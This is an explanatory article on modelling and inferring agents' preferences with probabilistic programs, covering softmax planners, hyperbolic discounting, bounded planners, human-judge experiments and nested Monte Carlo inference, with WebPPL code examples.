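*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* turns the recursion for expected utility into two functions that call each other. `act` returns the agent's softmax distribution over actions in a given state. `expectedUtility` computes the value of an action and calls `act` to predict the agent's next choice.

The textbook's simplest example is an agent on a line of whole numbers. The agent starts at 0, and on each of four turns it can move left, stay or move right. It gets utility 1 for each turn that it begins at position 3, so it can score only by moving right three times in a row. In this adapted version, the goal position is a parameter:

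```
var makeAgent = function(goal, alpha) {
  var act = dp.cache(function(position, turnsLeft) {
    return Infer({ model() {
      var move = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1]);
      factor(alpha * expectedUtility(position, move, turnsLeft));
      return move;
    }});
  });
  var expectedUtility = dp.cache(function(position, move, turnsLeft) {
    var reward = (position === goal) ? 1 : 0;
    if (turnsLeft === 1) {
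      return reward;
    } else {
      return reward + expectation(Infer({ model() {
        var next = position + move;
        var nextMove = sample(act(next, turnsLeft - 1));
        return expectedUtility(next, nextMove, turnsLeft - 1);
      }}));
    }
  });
  return { act: act };
};
```

With α = 100, the value in the textbook, the agent almost always moves right. With α = 1, it moves right on the first turn with probability 0.40, hardly more than the 0.33 of a random walker. `expectedUtility` predicts later actions with the same noisy `act`, so the agent expects to probably slip before it reaches the goal. The probability of moving right rises to 0.47 on the second turn and 0.58 on the third.

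An observer who wants to know whether the agent is heading for 3 or −3 wraps this agent in another `Infer`:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var goal = uniformDraw([3, -3]);
  var agent = makeAgent(goal, 1);
  map(function(step) {
    observe(agent.act(step.position, step.turnsLeft), step.move);
  }, trajectory);
  return goal;
}});
```

`observe` scores each recorded move, so the program doesn't have to generate whole paths until one matches, which is what made rejection sampling so slow. If the agent moves right three times, the probability that its goal is 3 rises from 0.50 to 0.57, then 0.65, then 0.76. With α = 100, the first move would be enough to identify the goal.

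The observer can also treat α as unknown. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a WebPPL tutorial, infers α from a list of Tom's restaurant choices, with his utilities fixed and every value of α from 0 to 5 equally likely at the start. If Tom always chose French food, his choices would be more probable the higher α was, so the estimate would move towards whatever upper limit the programmer had chosen.

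Evans and colleagues describe preference inference as inverting a decision-making process. The `observe` line works with any process that returns probabilities of actions, so a programmer can replace `makeAgent` with an agent that has false beliefs or biases without changing the observer's code.

### Storing results to save time

Without the `dp.cache` wrappers, the running time of `act` would grow exponentially with the number of turns. Three actions on each turn give 3ᵀ possible sequences over T turns, which is almost 3.5 billion for 20 turns. Most of this work is redundant. An agent that starts at 0 can be back there after two turns by staying put twice, going left and returning, or going right and returning, and the uncached program solves the rest of the problem separately for each of these three paths.

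`dp.cache` stores the result of a function call and reuses it when the function is called again with the same inputs. The agent on the line can be in only 2t + 1 positions after t turns, so 20 turns involve 400 combinations of position and time left. This makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and turns.

This is memoisation, as in Church's `mem`, but here it affects only speed, because `act` returns a whole distribution that is always the same for the same inputs. Memoising a coin toss, by contrast, would make every later toss repeat the first. `act` also has to compute its distribution exactly, as it does here by listing the possible actions. If the inner `Infer` used samples instead, its sampling error would carry over into the observer's posterior.

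The stored results apply to only one hypothesis about the agent, so an observer who considers 1,000 possible sets of utilities has to solve 1,000 planning problems. PolicyWalk likewise has to plan again when its proposed rewards change the best policy. Caching also helps less when the agent is uncertain about the world, because its choices depend on its beliefs and it seldom returns to exactly the same belief.

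### Agents who reason about each other

The observer can also be one of the agents. In a textbook game based on Stuhlmüller and Goodman's work, Alice and Bob are trying to meet at one of two bars without their phones. Each would ordinarily go to the more popular bar with probability 0.55. Alice's program draws a bar for herself, draws one for Bob from his program, and conditions on the two being the same. Bob's program does the same with hers. A depth parameter limits the recursion, which ends with Bob choosing by habit.

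If Alice assumes that Bob follows his habit, she goes to the popular bar with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.60. Each further level of reasoning multiplies the odds by 11/9, and at the textbook's depth of 10 the probability is 0.98. With caching, the program computes 20 distributions instead of calling the simplest version of Bob more than half a million times. Stuhlmüller's thesis develops a general algorithm that merges repeated computations of this kind, and shows that the algorithm can make reasoning about reasoning tractable.

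Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, object that Alice's reasoning makes no sense. If all she wants is to meet Bob, and he is more likely to be at the popular bar, she should go there every time. The 0.60 is the share of chance meetings that would happen at the popular bar if both followed their habits. The program conditions on a future meeting as if Alice already knew where Bob would be. The same criticism applies to Sally, who presses button a one time in ten although button b is always more likely to give her a cookie.

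Softmax choice over expected utilities avoids this mistake, because Alice averages over where Bob might be before she weighs her options. But Tolpin and Dobkin also object to exponentiated rewards. Treating softmax choice as approximately optimal implies that Alice would do better by always choosing the bar with the higher reward. She may go to the popular bar 55 per cent of the time because she sometimes wants loud music and company and sometimes wants to read in peace. Since the modeller made up the rewards, it would be odd to call her visits to the quiet bar errors because of them.

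They propose stating preferences as probabilities of choice. Let p be the probability that Alice chooses the popular bar when Bob is not a consideration. Let m be the probability that she would go to Bob's bar if she knew where he was going and otherwise liked the two bars equally. If she believes that Bob will be at the popular bar with probability q, the log-odds that she goes there are

log(p / (1 − p)) + (2q − 1) · log(m / (1 − m))

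With p and q at 0.55 and m at 0.9, Alice goes to the popular bar with probability 0.60. As she and Bob reason further about each other, this probability levels off at about 0.85 instead of approaching 1. If Bob strongly wants to meet Alice and she strongly wants to avoid him, their choices never settle, and they switch bars with each further level of reasoning. An observer would need to know how many levels deep such a pair reasons.

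Tolpin and Dobkin's formula is itself a softmax rule with α = 1. The term in p is the difference in reward between the bars, and the term log(m / (1 − m)) is the reward for meeting Bob. Their Alice also goes to the quiet bar 40 per cent of the time after one level of reasoning, so they defend the random behaviour that softmax produces and reject only the view that this randomness is error. Their argument against conditioning on the future is stronger, because accepting it changes the predictions.

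Inference about preferences works as before. In one of Tolpin and Dobkin's experiments, Alice watches where Bob goes on three occasions and infers how much he wants to meet her. They drew 100 pairs of samples from her posterior, one sample after three visits to the popular bar and the other after three visits to the other bar. In 96 pairs, Bob's wish to meet her was stronger in the sample for the popular bar. Tolpin and Dobkin conclude that Alice can be very confident that he wants to meet her, but the comparison shows only that visits to the popular bar indicate a stronger wish than visits to the other bar.

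The interpretation of the randomness matters to anyone who acts on the inferred preferences. In another of Tolpin and Dobkin's examples, Bob eats scrambled eggs on about 60 per cent of mornings and porridge on the rest. A helper who took this for a noisy preference for eggs would serve him eggs every day, and they expect he would be less happy with his breakfasts.

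## Preferences of biased and misinformed agents, 2015–2017

An observer can also mistake an error for a preference, the reverse of the mistake Bob's helper would have made. In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Fred smokes every day although he knows the health risks, has tried to quit several times and still wants to. Suppose he smokes on 95 days out of 100. If his choices follow softmax, smoking must have a higher expected utility for him than not smoking, by log(19)/α. Changing α changes the size of this gap but not its direction, because softmax always gives the option with higher expected utility the higher probability. Random error could explain an occasional lapse by someone who prefers not to smoke, but not lapses nearly every day.

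A false belief doesn't explain Fred's behaviour well either. An agent in a POMDP changes its beliefs only when it observes something. Fred would have to observe something each day that convinced him smoking was worthwhile, and something after each cigarette that convinced him it was not. The textbook points out that his cravings change what he wants but give him no new information about the world. A low α would make Fred erratic in everything, but he may be perfectly reliable in the rest of his life.

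Evans and colleagues warn that a model could predict a smoker's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. Their remedy is to write systematic errors into the agent program and infer them together with the preferences. In their model, θ has five parts:

- U, the utility of each restaurant on the map
- p(s), the agent's initial beliefs, for instance about which restaurants are open
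- k, the rate at which the agent discounts the future
- α, the rationality parameter
- Y, the agent's type, which determines whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees the effect of discounting on its own later choices

Evans and colleagues give each part a uniform prior over a limited range, replace the continuous ranges with a grid of values, and compute the posterior by enumeration.

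### Preferences that reverse with time

Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but many of them change their minds when the 30th day arrives and they could have $100 at once. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal. It multiplies the utility of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + kd), a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With k = 1, and with utility equal to the number of dollars, the two payments have these values:

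| Time of the decision | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |
| 9 days before | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| On the day | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

The preference switches when the first payment is nine days away. Exponential discounting, which multiplies utility by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces a reversal. With a factor of 0.95 per day, the later payment is worth 4.5 per cent more than the earlier one, however far off they are.

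Hyperbolic discounting also makes a softmax agent less decisive about distant outcomes. With α = 1, the agent chooses the $110 only 55 per cent of the time when the payments are a month away, because their discounted values differ by 0.21. On the day itself, the difference is 45, and the agent almost always takes the $100.

For a plan of many steps, Evans and colleagues add the delay d to the recursion for expected utility:

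EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The agent sets d to zero whenever it actually acts, and d grows by one with each step it imagines. The discount function alone does not determine how the agent predicts a′, its own next action. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), distinguished naive people, who do not foresee their self-control problems, from sophisticated people, who do. The following function, adapted from Evans and colleagues' program, computes expected utility for a Naive agent. Here `act` is the softmax choice function from the number-line example, with the delay as an input instead of the turns left:

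```
var expectedUtility = function(place, move, delay) {
  return isFinal(place) ? 0 :
    utility(place, move) / (1 + k * delay) +
    expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var next = transition(place, move);
      var predicted = sample(act(next, delay + 1));
      return expectedUtility(next, predicted, delay + 1);
    }}));
};
```

When this agent predicts its next action, it passes `delay + 1` to `act`, so it assumes that its future self will share its present view of what is near and what is far. Changing that one argument makes the agent Sophisticated:

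```
      var predicted = sample(act(next, 0));
```

The Sophisticated agent now predicts its next choice as if the next step were the present, which is how it will choose when it gets there. The following line still passes `delay + 1`, so the agent judges the results of that choice by its current preferences.

### Temptation on the way to the cafe

On the street map, the donut chain has two branches. The near branch is four steps from the starting point and the far branch is five. The direct route to the vegetarian cafe takes seven steps and passes the far branch, while a detour that avoids that branch takes nine. Each restaurant has an immediate utility, which the agent gets on arrival, and a delayed utility, which it gets one step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting but later regretted.

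Suppose a donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the cafe gives 0 and then 6. Without discounting, the cafe is clearly better, with a total of 6 against 0. If k = 1, and we ignore noise and the effort of walking, the options have these values at three points along the direct route:

| Position | Far donut branch | Cafe by the direct route | Cafe by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
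| Turning for the detour | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Beside the far branch | 1.67 | 1.20 | – |

Alice, who is Naive, takes the direct route because the cafe looks best from where she starts. When she passes the donut shop's far branch, she finds the donuts more attractive and goes in, although she could have had the same donuts a step sooner at the near branch. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated, so she foresees that the direct route would end in a donut shop and takes the detour. An agent without discounting or random errors would never follow either path, because a shorter route leads to the same food.

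An observer can infer the cafe's delayed utility from these paths. With the other numbers held fixed, Alice's path is possible only if that utility is between 3 and about 8.3. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the near branch, and if it were higher, she would have resisted the donuts. Beth's detour requires a value between 4.5 and about 8.3. If the cafe were worth less to her, she would prefer the far donut branch by the time she reached the turning, and if it were worth more, she would trust herself on the direct route.

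Evans and colleagues' posterior has the same structure. Its explanation for Alice's path is either very high noise or a Naive agent who values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist temptation. For Beth's path, the cafe's utility and the discount rate must be in balance, because if she valued the cafe highly and discounted little, she would have had no reason to avoid the donut shop.

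Beth's detour also passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the observer is unsure whether she knows that, the posterior includes the possibility that she wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. Her path is then most plausible if she was confident the shop was open and valued noodles highly. If she thought it was closed, her walk gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

The difference between what an agent chooses and what it prefers is clearest over several walks. Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks in which the same agent ate twice at a donut shop and once at the cafe, which it reached by Beth's detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and this rose when they made high noise less likely in the prior. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour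 only as noise.

### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), they recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and treated human judgements as a "gold standard" for simple everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated, from 1 to 3, four explanations that Evans and colleagues had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study, where people explained the paths in their own words. Participants gave the highest ratings to temptation for Alice's path and to avoiding temptation for Beth's. Alternatives such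 as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks scored lower. The earlier episodes had made a simple preference for donuts less plausible, so this experiment tested only whether people would use temptation to explain an exception.

In the second experiment, participants no longer saw earlier episodes or were told that the agent was well informed. They saw one path and wrote their own explanations for it. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, on a map that now showed the noodle shop as closed. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and other, and compared them with the probability that the model gave to the path under each corresponding assumption. For example, they counted an agent as wrongly believing the noodle shop was open if it gave a probability above 0.85 to the shop being open.

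The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring categories, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories, one of them "other". False beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, which is more informative. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities, like the range from 3 to 8.3 above, while a mistaken belief about which shops are open produces them for many.

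In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, with two visits to a donut shop and one to the cafe, and judged which the agent preferred. Fifty-four per cent chose the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of ±7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for 50 people, and the correct interval is nearer ±14. If all 50 had answered by tossing a coin, a cafe majority at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The result is poor evidence that people lean towards the cafe, but good evidence that they don't just equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, since almost everyone would then have answered "donuts".

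The closeness of 54 per cent and 0.59 is also hard to interpret, because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of belief. If all 50 participants had assigned the same probabilities as the model and named the more probable answer, they would all have chosen the cafe. Participants may also have understood "prefers" differently from how the model defines it. In the model, the agent prefers the restaurant with the higher utility before discounting. This definition assumes that a person's patient view is the true one.

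Agreement with human judges can show that a model captures how people interpret each other, but not that those interpretations are correct. Capturing them matters for a system that has to make sense to its users, and the agreement supports including false beliefs and temptation in the set of hypotheses. The 2015 and 2016 papers used invented scenarios, so there were no real preferences against which to check either the model or the participants, and both could make the same mistakes. The project's original plan, as Kumar reproduces it, was to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences. Evans and colleagues named more realistic domains and alternatives to human judgement as the two priorities for further work.

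### Learning from someone who procrastinates

Many tasks are unpleasant to do and bring a reward only later, and O'Donoghue and Rabin found that naive people put such tasks off. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* examines what an observer should conclude from the delay. Evans and his co-authors began it in 2016 to explain their approach at greater length than their papers allowed.

An agent has ten days to complete a task. Each day it can wait or work. Working brings an immediate penalty of 1 and, the next day, a reward R minus 0.1 for every day the agent has waited. The agent waits eight days and works on the ninth, the last day it can still earn the reward.

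The textbook compares two observers. Both know the costs but not R or α. R could be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8, and α could be any power of ten from 0.1 to 1,000. The first observer assumes the agent does not discount. The second also considers Naive agents, with k equally likely to be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

An agent that does not discount gains nothing by waiting. It should work on the first day if R is at least 2, and never if R is 0.5. As the days pass, the first observer therefore becomes almost certain that the agent doesn't care enough about the task to do it. With two days left, this observer assigns a probability of only 0.005 to the agent working at the last minute.

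A Naive agent can put off a task even though it cares about the reward. For example, with k = 2 and R = 4, working on the first day is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33, while working the next day is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45, so the agent decides to wait. The next day it makes the same comparison with nearly the same numbers and puts the task off again. By the ninth day, waiting until tomorrow is no longer a useful option. Working that day is worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07, which is slightly better than doing nothing, so the agent does the task.

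The second observer's hypotheses include 40 combinations of R and k. If we ignore noise, 16 of them lead the agent to wait for all eight days, and four of those 16 lead it to work on the ninth, so the probability of last-minute work is 0.25. The textbook's full calculation, which averages over α, gives about 0.2. The probability is this low because the agent may really not care, or may discount so heavily that it would not work even on the last day.

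When the agent does the work, the first observer revises almost all its estimates. No noise-free agent in its set waits eight days and then works, so it concludes that the agent is extremely erratic and that the reward is far greater than the cost. The second observer also raises its estimate of R, since the four remaining combinations have rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8, but it hardly changes its estimate of α. It would expect the same person to leave the next assignment until the last minute, while the first observer would expect erratic behaviour in general.

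In *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, Evans and Goodman (2015) consider someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper, due in eight days, and never does. Each day the promise remains unfulfilled subtracts a tiny amount from the person's utility, doing the work subtracts 1, and helping adds a reward R for every day left. Someone who planned perfectly would help immediately if R exceeded about 0.17, and otherwise would never promise. An observer who assumes optimal planning infers that R is low and that the person's choices are very noisy, because making the promise was pointless. An observer who allows for discounting also infers a fairly low R, but a higher one than the first observer, because the person may have sincerely expected to do the work the next day.

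Both comparisons favour the observer whose hypotheses include discounting, but discounting is not the only possible cause of delay. *Procrastination as temporal decision making*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, simulates explanations that work where discounting fails or is absent. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, conclude that even optimal decisions can account for some delay. An observer who considered only discounting would attribute these delays to a bias the person may not have.

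### Agents who plan with limited effort

Discounting is a bias, a departure from good planning that a computer could easily avoid. The textbook separates biases from cognitive bounds, the limits on time and memory that affect any planner. For example, a visitor walking around a large city forgets where most of the restaurants were. Evans and Goodman's paper models several bounded planners, and the textbook develops two of them further. Models from 2020 onwards treat limited search for a plan as a separate source of error.

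One of Evans and Goodman's planners judges risks by simulating a few outcomes. For example, John can climb a tall, spectacular peak with a small chance of disaster, or a shorter, safe one. He knows the risk, but he simulates each option N times and averages the results instead of calculating its expected utility. If N is 10 and the risk is 1 per cent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of his simulations includes a disaster, in which case he chooses as though the tall peak were safe.

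Suppose the short peak is worth 100 to John and a disaster would cost him 1,000. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and he climbs the tall peak, an observer who assumes he plans exactly and without noise must conclude that the tall peak is worth at least 222 to him. But John overlooks even a risk this high 35 per cent of the time, and would then climb the tall peak if it were worth 101. If a disaster would cost 10,000, the observer's minimum rises to 1,222, though John overlooks the risk just as often. Kumar reports that the paper showed such errors can become arbitrarily large.

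The textbook's Reward-myopic agent replans at every step, each time as if time would run out after a fixed number of steps. This requires much less computation and often works well, but it fails when the benefit comes late, as on a mountain that gets more exhausting to climb until the summit. It also makes the agent reluctant to explore. Given repeated choices between an option that always gives chocolate and an unfamiliar one, the agent chooses chocolate, even though it thinks the unfamiliar option has a 30 per cent chance of always giving champagne, worth 20 to it, and a 70 per cent chance of always giving nothing.

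With ten choices ahead, a perfect planner would choose chocolate first only if it were worth at least 16.2, because one disappointing trial is a small loss compared with the possible gain of ten glasses of champagne. With two choices ahead, the threshold would be 9.2. An agent that considers only the next choice chooses chocolate whenever it is worth more than 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many choices remain. An observer who assumes optimal planning therefore infers a stronger taste for chocolate the longer the series is. In the textbook's simulation, an observer who also considers short-sighted agents partly attributes the lack of exploration to short-sightedness.

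The Update-myopic agent takes all future rewards into account but assumes that it will stop learning after a few steps. Suppose it knows a restaurant of quality 3, and knows that two neighbouring restaurants some blocks away have qualities 5 and 0, but not which is which. It could walk over, look through the windows and choose the better one. If the walk takes more steps than it expects to keep learning for, it assumes it will have to guess on arrival, for an average quality of 2.5, so it may settle for the restaurant it knows. An observer who assumes perfect planning would need another explanation, perhaps a strong dislike of walking.

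Each of these agents gives the observer another explanation for the same behaviour. Someone who never tries the unfamiliar option may love chocolate, plan only one step ahead, or be more pessimistic about the alternative than the observer supposes. The textbook's simulation rules out the last explanation by telling the observer what the agent believes. An observer who considers more hypotheses is less likely to omit the true one, but is left with more that fit the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that behaviour alone is not enough, in general, to separate preferences from biases.

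## How the posterior is computed, 2014–2018 and since

Each extra hypothesis about an agent's biases requires more computation. Evans and colleagues could enumerate their hypotheses because each unknown had only a short grid of values. Five unknowns with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and each combination is a separate planning problem. An observer who can't solve them all has to approximate the posterior. The choice of algorithm depends on what the agent program can supply.

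### One problem, six algorithms

In one test case, the agent on the number line starts at 0 with four turns and α = 1. Its goal is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and it moves right three times. Those moves have a probability of 0.107 if the goal is 3 and 0.034 if it is −3, so the posterior probability of 3 is 0.76.

| Method | What the agent program must supply | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
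| Enumeration | A finite list of hypotheses, actions and outcomes | Many unknowns at once |
| Rejection sampling | Simulated behaviour | Long or very precise observations |
| MCMC | The probability of the observed behaviour | Good explanations with only bad ones between them |
| SMC | The probability of each new action | Too few particles near the truth |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A likelihood with a slope in every unknown | Discrete goals, agents who never err |
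| Variational inference | Usually the same | Posteriors with a more complicated shape than the approximation |

Enumeration gives the 0.76 exactly, provided there are few enough hypotheses to list.

Rejection sampling draws a goal, simulates three moves, and keeps the run if all three match the record. Here it keeps about 7 per cent of its runs, and the goal is 3 in 76 per cent of those. It doesn't need to compute the probability of a move, so it works with any agent program that runs. But, as with Church's `query`, it keeps almost no runs when the record is long or very exact.

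MCMC moves between the two goals. It always accepts a proposal to move from −3 to 3 and accepts the reverse with probability 0.034 / 0.107, or about 0.31, so in the long run it spends 76 per cent of its time at 3. The simplest implementation reruns the whole program after each proposal. Later implementations store intermediate results and rerun only the parts that the proposal affects.

The walk can get stuck. Suppose Sally presses button b on five visits, always with the same goal. She may want a cookie and know what the buttons do, or she may want a bagel and have the buttons mixed up. With equal priors, the two explanations are equally probable. An algorithm that changes either her goal or her belief, but not both at once, has to pass through a hypothesis that is 9⁵ = 59,049 times less probable. In 10,000 steps it would usually never leave the explanation it started with, so the observer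 would be almost certain of one explanation when both are equally probable. A proposal that changes both at once solves the problem, but the programmer has to know that it is needed.

SMC starts with many particles, each with its own goal, and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the latest move given that goal. This gives the observer an estimate after every step. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm resamples, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. Resampling cannot introduce a new goal. With 1,000 possible goals and 100 particles, the true goal is missing from the initial set about 90 per cent of the time. A common remedy is to add MCMC steps after resampling so particles can move to other goals.

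The last two methods use the slope of the likelihood. If the cafe is worth an unknown amount u to the woman at the donut shop, the log-likelihood of her walking on rises with u at a rate of α(1 − P(walk on)). With α = 1, that rate is 0.14 at u = 3, where she is already likely to walk on under the model, and 0.5 where she is as likely to walk on as not. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a form of MCMC that follows such slopes to distant values that are still probable. Variational inference takes a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts their parameters to fit the posterior as closely as possible. *BlackJAX* (2024) credits automatic differentiation, which computes slopes directly from a program's code, with making both methods practical for general models.

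There is no slope between a goal of 3 and a goal of −3. The likelihood is also flat, except for sudden jumps, when the agent always takes the best action. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it misrepresents a posterior that supports two separate explanations.

### Sampling inside sampling

All of these methods except rejection sampling need the probability of an action. If the agent chooses by inference, that probability is the action's weight divided by the total weight of all the actions the agent could have taken, and this total depends on the hypothesis. A program can compute the total exactly if it can list the actions and their outcomes, but otherwise has to estimate it from samples.

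Tom's choice of restaurant shows the resulting error. Suppose his program draws a restaurant, simulates M meals there, and calls `factor` with their average utility. With M = 1, this is the faulty `weightByOutcome`, and he chooses the French restaurant with probability 0.38. The probability rises to 0.72 with M = 10 and 0.875 with M = 100, but the correct value is 0.89. These are the program's exact outputs, so running it more often would not correct them. The average utility of a few simulated meals is right on average, but its exponential is too high on average, because a sample above the expected utility raises the weight by more than a sample equally far below lowers it. This inflates the Italian restaurant's weight more because its meals vary more in utility.

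Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, analysed the general problem of estimating

I = E_y[ f(y, E_z[φ(y, z)]) ]

with N samples of y and, for each of them, M samples of z. For Tom, y is the restaurant, z is the meal, φ is its utility, and f is the exponential. Raising N reduces the random variation in the estimate but leaves the bias, which disappears only as M grows too.

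The rate at which the error shrinks depends on f. If f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded, and the variances are finite, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/N + 1/M. For a total of T = NM samples, increasing N and M in proportion is best and gives a rate of 1/√T. If f is also continuously differentiable with a bounded second derivative, the error falls as 1/N + 1/M². It is then best to increase N in proportion to M², which gives a rate of 1/T^(2/3). Both rates are slower than the 1/T of ordinary Monte Carlo.

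Each further level of nesting makes this worse. With D levels, the rates are 1/T^(1/(D+1)) and 1/T^(2/(D+2)). The table shows how many times more samples are needed to cut the typical error to a tenth, and so the mean squared error to a hundredth.

| Levels of nesting | Smooth f | f only Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

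These rates are worst-case guarantees, but Rainforth and colleagues also observed them in practice, including in a simulated clinic that treats patients only if the estimated chance of success passes a threshold. That rule is discontinuous, like the choices of an agent who always takes the best action, so it meets neither condition. The ideal split between N and M applies only to very large samples. In one test problem with 1,000 samples in total, the best N was close to T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3).

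Nesting adds little computation in some special cases. If f is linear, a fixed M is enough, even M = 1. If y has only finitely many values, the program can estimate the inner average once for each value from a large sample, and the error again falls as 1/N. Many goal-inference problems have finitely many goals and states, so the program can estimate the agent's choice probabilities once for each combination and store them.

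Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, found that existing languages did not meet the general requirement. In Anglican, a Lisp-like language, a program can sample from the result of an inner inference, but each inner inference gets a fixed amount of computation, so the outer answer converges to the wrong distribution. Observing the inner result instead of sampling from it has the same problem, because the inner distribution still has to be normalised. Rainforth proposed an estimator that increases the number of inner samples as the run proceeds, without going back to earlier samples. Its bias is at most twice that of the standard scheme with the same total number of samples.

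By contrast, a program can multiply a run's weight by an unbiased estimate of a probability. The estimate enters the weight linearly, so using a fixed number of inner samples does not distort the posterior.

### Planners whose paths have no computable probability

Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, used estimates of this kind to observe agents that move through continuous space. Like Ramírez and Geffner, they use a planner that looks for a single path, here a fast randomised one of the kind found in robots and video games. It operates as follows:

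1. It grows a tree of reachable points from the start by repeatedly picking a random point and extending the tree part of the way towards it, if no obstacle intervenes.
2. Once the tree is large enough and one of its points has a clear line to the goal, it takes the path through the tree.
3. It removes unnecessary corners and shortens the path with small random adjustments.
4. It repeats the process from new trees and keeps the shortest path, which the agent walks at constant speed.

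The numbers of adjustments and repetitions have the same role as α, since a planner that does more of both gets closer to the shortest route. But the planner makes thousands of random choices, and many sets of choices can lead to the same path. The probability of a path is an integral over all these sets, which is too hard to compute.

The first technique, cascading resimulation, avoids computing it. The algorithm proposes a new goal and runs the planner to get a new path. In the acceptance ratio of MCMC, the planner's probability for each path appears twice, once because the model assigns it and once because the planner generated the proposal, so it cancels. If the goals also come from the prior, the ratio is simply

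P(recorded positions | new path) / P(recorded positions | old path)

The model has to allow for noise in the recorded positions, or this ratio would nearly always be zero. The method also wastes computation if few simulated paths come close to the recorded positions.

The second technique, nested inference, estimates the missing probability. An auxiliary program q looks at a path and proposes sets of internal choices u that might have produced it. After K such proposals, the estimate is

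P̂(path | goal) = (1/K) Σ P(u_k, path | goal) / q(u_k | path, goal)

This estimate is right on average for any K. MCMC with these estimates therefore converges to the true posterior, even with K = 1, provided q can propose every set of choices that could have produced the path. A poor q slows the algorithm but doesn't bias it.

A neural network can serve as q. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a planner 10,000 times with random goals, recorded its internal choices, and trained a network to recover the important ones from the goal and the path. This requires a version of the planner that records its choices as well as returning a path.

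They demonstrated the methods on three problems, each with fewer than 50 lines of probabilistic code. In the first, a simulated drone flies near an enclosure with openings at the top and bottom. The drone does not take the short route in through the bottom opening, so the inferred goals lie outside the enclosure. If the bottom opening is blocked, the same flight no longer looks like a detour to a goal inside, and a sizeable share of the inferred goals fall there.

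In the second, the drone may first fly to an unknown waypoint. Cascading resimulation does badly here because it proposes waypoints at random and seldom finds one that fits. When the neural network proposed the waypoints, the algorithm produced accurate results at a median of 115 milliseconds per sample, while the alternatives were still inaccurate after a similar running time. The network was trained on only one map and one starting point, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on others.

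The third used a video of two people walking around tables towards the same place. The estimated probability that they shared a destination was 0.63 after a short stretch and 0.82 after a longer one. Each figure comes from 60 runs of the algorithm, so its sampling error is five or six percentage points. Thirty people who judged the same video also became more confident over time. One video is weak evidence about accuracy, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their examples preliminary for robotics and driving.

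### Agents who model their opponents

In 2018, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate modelled a chase through city streets. The chaser wants to keep the runner in sight, and the runner wants to arrive quickly without being seen, so each must predict the other's route. Full nested inference would be slow. Tolpin and Dobkin report that the model instead conditions each level of reasoning on a single sample from the level below, and they argue that this gives wrong answers.

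They again object that the agent plans as if she knew the future. Suppose Alice now wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the popular bar 55 per cent of the time. She does best by always going to the quiet bar. If she plans from a single sample of Bob's choice, she goes to whichever bar he is not at in that sample, and so chooses the quiet bar only 55 per cent of the time.

This is the M = 1 case of Tom's program. The shortcut's error is small when players are very noisy (low α) and grows as they choose more carefully (high α). If avoiding Bob is worth 1 to Alice and α = 1, the shortcut gives the quiet bar a probability of 0.523, while the correct softmax value is 0.525. With α = 10, it gives 0.55 instead of 0.73.

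Programmers can make the same error by accident. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebPPL program in which Zoe looks for Ali without knowing which bar he has chosen. The program draws a bar for each of them and adds 10 to the run's score if the bars match. If Ali were equally likely to be in any of ten bars, it would calculate their chance of meeting as 99.96 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. WebPPL has no way to mark which variables Zoe controls and which she can only guess at.

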